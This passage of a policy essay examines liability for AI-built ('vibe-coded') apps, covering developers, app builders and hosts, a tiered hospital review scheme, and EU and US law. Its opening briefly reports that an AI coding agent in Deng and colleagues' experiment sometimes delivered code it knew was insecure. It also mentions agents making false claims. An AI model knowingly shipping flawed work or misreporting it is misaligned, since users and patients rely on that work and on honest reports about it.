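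Model developers can correct a model's bad behaviour for all its users at once. The agent in Deng and colleagues' experiment sometimes delivered code that it had recognised as insecure, and only a model's developer can train it out of doing that. But the developer doesn't see the clinic's finished database or choose the app builder's default settings, so it can't be responsible for every app. It could reasonably be required to measure how often its agents make false claims and insecure choices, and to report the results to app builders, which could then add checks where the model is weak.

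The contracts make it harder to hold a model developer responsible. Lovable accepts no liability for failures by the AI companies it relies on, and Base44's customers also agree to the AI companies' own terms. If a model causes a fault, the manager may have to deal with a company she has never heard of.

Hosts and app stores can stop an app from reaching the public, whoever made it, although web apps don't have to go through an app store. Lovable and Replit are hosts, but a separate company often runs the database and could warn when a table is open to the public. Reviewing every app by hand would be impractical. At ten minutes each, checking the 1.2 million projects that Lovable's users start every week would take 5,000 people working full time. Many of those projects never go online, so reviewing only published apps would take fewer people. Hosts are better placed to run automatic checks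 and respond quickly to reports than to judge whether an app is good.

The state can protect people the contracts leave out, such as the patients, who have no say when the manager and the app builder agree on who pays for what. A minimum legal standard also keeps a careful company from losing customers to a cheaper, careless one. But governments learn about most faults only after someone reports them, and they write rules much more slowly than companies change their products. They can require companies to keep strangers from reading medical records, but they should be wary of prescribing how to test for this.

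### How an institution can do it

An employer knows its work better than an app builder does, and it can pay for expertise that one employee can't. Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, propose a system for hospitals. The researchers are mostly eye doctors, with a range of programming experience, who have built such tools themselves. They sort tools into three tiers:

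| Tier | What it covers | What the hospital expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal tools with no patient data and no bearing on clinical decisions | The maker tests the tool and keeps basic notes on how it works |
| 2 | Administrative tools for a team, such as a scheduling tool | A second person reviews the logic, a named person maintains the tool, and the maker tells the IT or data protection staff |
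| 3 | Tools that patients use, that hold identifiable data, or that can directly influence clinical decisions | The hospital formally tests and reviews the tool before use, preferably with help from a professional developer |

Ong and colleagues want to prevent "shadow IT", meaning tools that staff use without the institution's knowledge. An institution can't review an app it has never heard of, so the rules must be light enough that staff don't hide what they build. In the first tier, the maker doesn't need anyone's permission.

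One example from Ong and colleagues is a calculator that counts the weeks between eye injections. A clinician built it in under 15 minutes, and it saves about 30 seconds per patient. They put it in the first tier because only its maker uses it and the arithmetic is simple. But doctors use that interval to decide when the next injection is due, so a wrong answer could affect treatment. Someone also checked the calculator's code by hand, which a clinician who does not code could not have done.

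The second example, Cataract Calendar, prints a schedule of eye drops for patients recovering from surgery. Its makers built the prototype with Lovable, and it won a hackathon at Moorfields, a London eye hospital. Ong and colleagues place it in the second tier, moving to the third as patients begin to use it. They plan quality checks and a data protection review before testing it in real surgical care. The makers can use the prototype to show colleagues what they want, and the hospital can still stop it before it can confuse a patient.

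Ong and colleagues propose this but do not test whether it prevents harm. The proposal also depends on having an institution to review the work. The clinic's booking page would belong in the third tier because patients use it and it holds their details. But the manager has no data protection department, so she would be reviewing her own work. For small businesses, either the app builder has to supply the review or the owner has to buy it from someone else.

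### What the law requires

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU has had such rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive extends them to software, including AI, and to psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025). It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition* notes.

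Each of the 27 member states has to write the Directive into its own law, and many are late. In September, Baird (2026) counted three that had finished and twelve more with draft laws. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In a country that misses the deadline, a patient suing a company will generally have to rely on the old national law.

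Where it applies, the Directive overrides "as is" clauses, because a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. Consumers can also claim for lost data, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Januschewsky adds that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money they lose, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

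A small business can be a manufacturer too. Januschewsky, who works in communications, builds tools with Claude Code and is about to release a first app for other people, argues that the Directive matters more than the EU's AI Act for small firms in this position. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer even includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so the clinic might count as the manufacturer of its booking page. Courts have yet to decide when the app builder would share the manufacturer's liability.

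Neither of the clinic's faults fits the Directive well. A patient who turns up on the wrong Friday loses a morning and perhaps some pay, and the Directive does not cover those losses. A leak of medical details is a breach of privacy, which does not by itself give anyone a claim under the Directive. The patient might have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness. The rules would matter more if the clinic's app prescribed exercises that injured someone.

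The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more useful after a leak. It lets people claim compensation when someone breaks its rules on handling their data, even if they have lost no money. The clinic would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the app builder a processor, which handles the data on the clinic's behalf. Both must take security measures that suit the risk, so the app builder can't leave all of the security to the clinic, even if its terms give the clinic "sole" responsibility.

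The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other duties, including secure default settings, start in December 2027.

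A hobbyist who gives away an app with no plan to earn anything from it is probably not a manufacturer under this Act, which covers only products supplied as part of a commercial activity. But a free app can still be commercial, for example if its maker uses it to sell another service or requires users to provide personal data for purposes such as advertising. Ordinary websites and online services mostly fall outside the Act unless they support a product such as a phone app, so the clinic's booking page is probably exempt, although a phone app with the same fault might not be.

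The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. EU lawmakers are now split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meanwhile, people harmed by a faulty AI system in ways the Directive doesn't cover must rely on the GDPR, contracts and national law.

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive. Product liability there is mainly state law, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, but that case concerned a teenager's death, not a data leak.

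American contract law generally lets a company sell software "as is" and limit the damages it will pay, as long as the terms are clear and not grossly unfair. The commercial code that most states have adopted presumes that it is unfair to limit damages for physical injury from consumer goods, but not for business losses. Whether the code covers online software services is unsettled. If it does, Base44's business-only rule could make its limits on damages easier to defend.

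Customers have a better argument when a company's advertising is deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such claims, and small print does not excuse a misleading headline. In early 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC could test a promise to protect sensitive data more easily than a slogan like "If you can describe it, you can build it". But it acts in few cases, and usually after customers have relied on the claim.

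### Would strict duties stop people from building?

Heavy rules could stop people from making useful software. Ong and colleagues describe a "long tail" of needs in medicine too small or specialised for a company to serve. They compare vibe coding to the arrival of personal computers, which let people make their own budgets and databases. Nobody needs a licence to write a spreadsheet, even though spreadsheets contain many errors.

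The injection calculator shows how easily a rule's burden could outweigh its benefit. If a formal review took ten hours, the calculator would have to serve 1,200 patients to save that much time. Faced with that review, its maker would probably go back to counting weeks on a calendar, which is also prone to error. Similarly, the clinic's alternative to a vibe-coded booking page may be a paper diary that someone can lose, rather than a professionally built app.

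But many of the most useful duties would take the user no time. An app builder can keep apps private until their owners choose to share them, and can check before publication whether a stranger could read the database. The calculator's maker would notice neither. The company might raise its prices slightly to pay for the tests, but an automatic test costs very little per app when it runs on millions of them.

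The freedom to build also justifies risks to oneself better than risks to other people. Someone who loses their own recipes to a bad app has more or less accepted that risk, but the clinic's patients haven't accepted theirs, because nobody has told them how the manager made the page or who checked it.

The duties can grow with the data an app holds and the people it affects. Ong and colleagues' tiers do this for hospitals, and app builders could use a similar scale:

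| App | The user's duties | The app builder's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Only its maker uses it, and it holds nobody else's data | None | Keep it private by default and make backups |
| A team or club uses it, and it holds names and contact details | State who may see what, and name someone to deal with problems | Also test those limits before publication and after each change |
| The public uses it, or it holds data about health, money or children | Also approve tests of the most important rules, and have an expert review the login, access rules and backups | Also keep a record that the agent can't alter, and alert the owner to failures that affect people |

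The expert review in the last row would cost the clinic a few hundred dollars, and some charities and very small businesses could not afford it. App builders could offer a shared reviewer or a standard booking app that an expert has already checked. If neither is available, it is reasonable to expect the clinic to leave the reason for visiting off its form. This would make the page less convenient but reduce the harm from a leak.

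European law already exempts some small projects, but the exemption often depends on whether the project is commercial. A volunteer's free phone app that stores the medical details of 10,000 people may be exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, while a paid to-do list app with 20 customers is covered. The type of data and the number of people affected would be a better guide to the risk.

Apps also change, and their owners may not notice when a change brings different duties. The manager might start with a private rota, then add patients' names, and then a box for their symptoms. The app builder can see the new box and the growing number of visitors, so it should be the one to tell her that her duties have changed. It will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a symptom diary contains only patients invented for a training course, so she needs an easy way to correct it.

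The user should be able to override some warnings, because only she knows which data she means to make public. If the warning reads "Table lacks row-level security", nobody can tell from her click whether she accepted the risk or failed to understand it, so the app builder should stay responsible. If it reads "Anyone on the internet can read the phone numbers of your 214 patients", she can prevent the leak more easily than anyone else by not publishing. If she publishes anyway, it is fair to hold her responsible.
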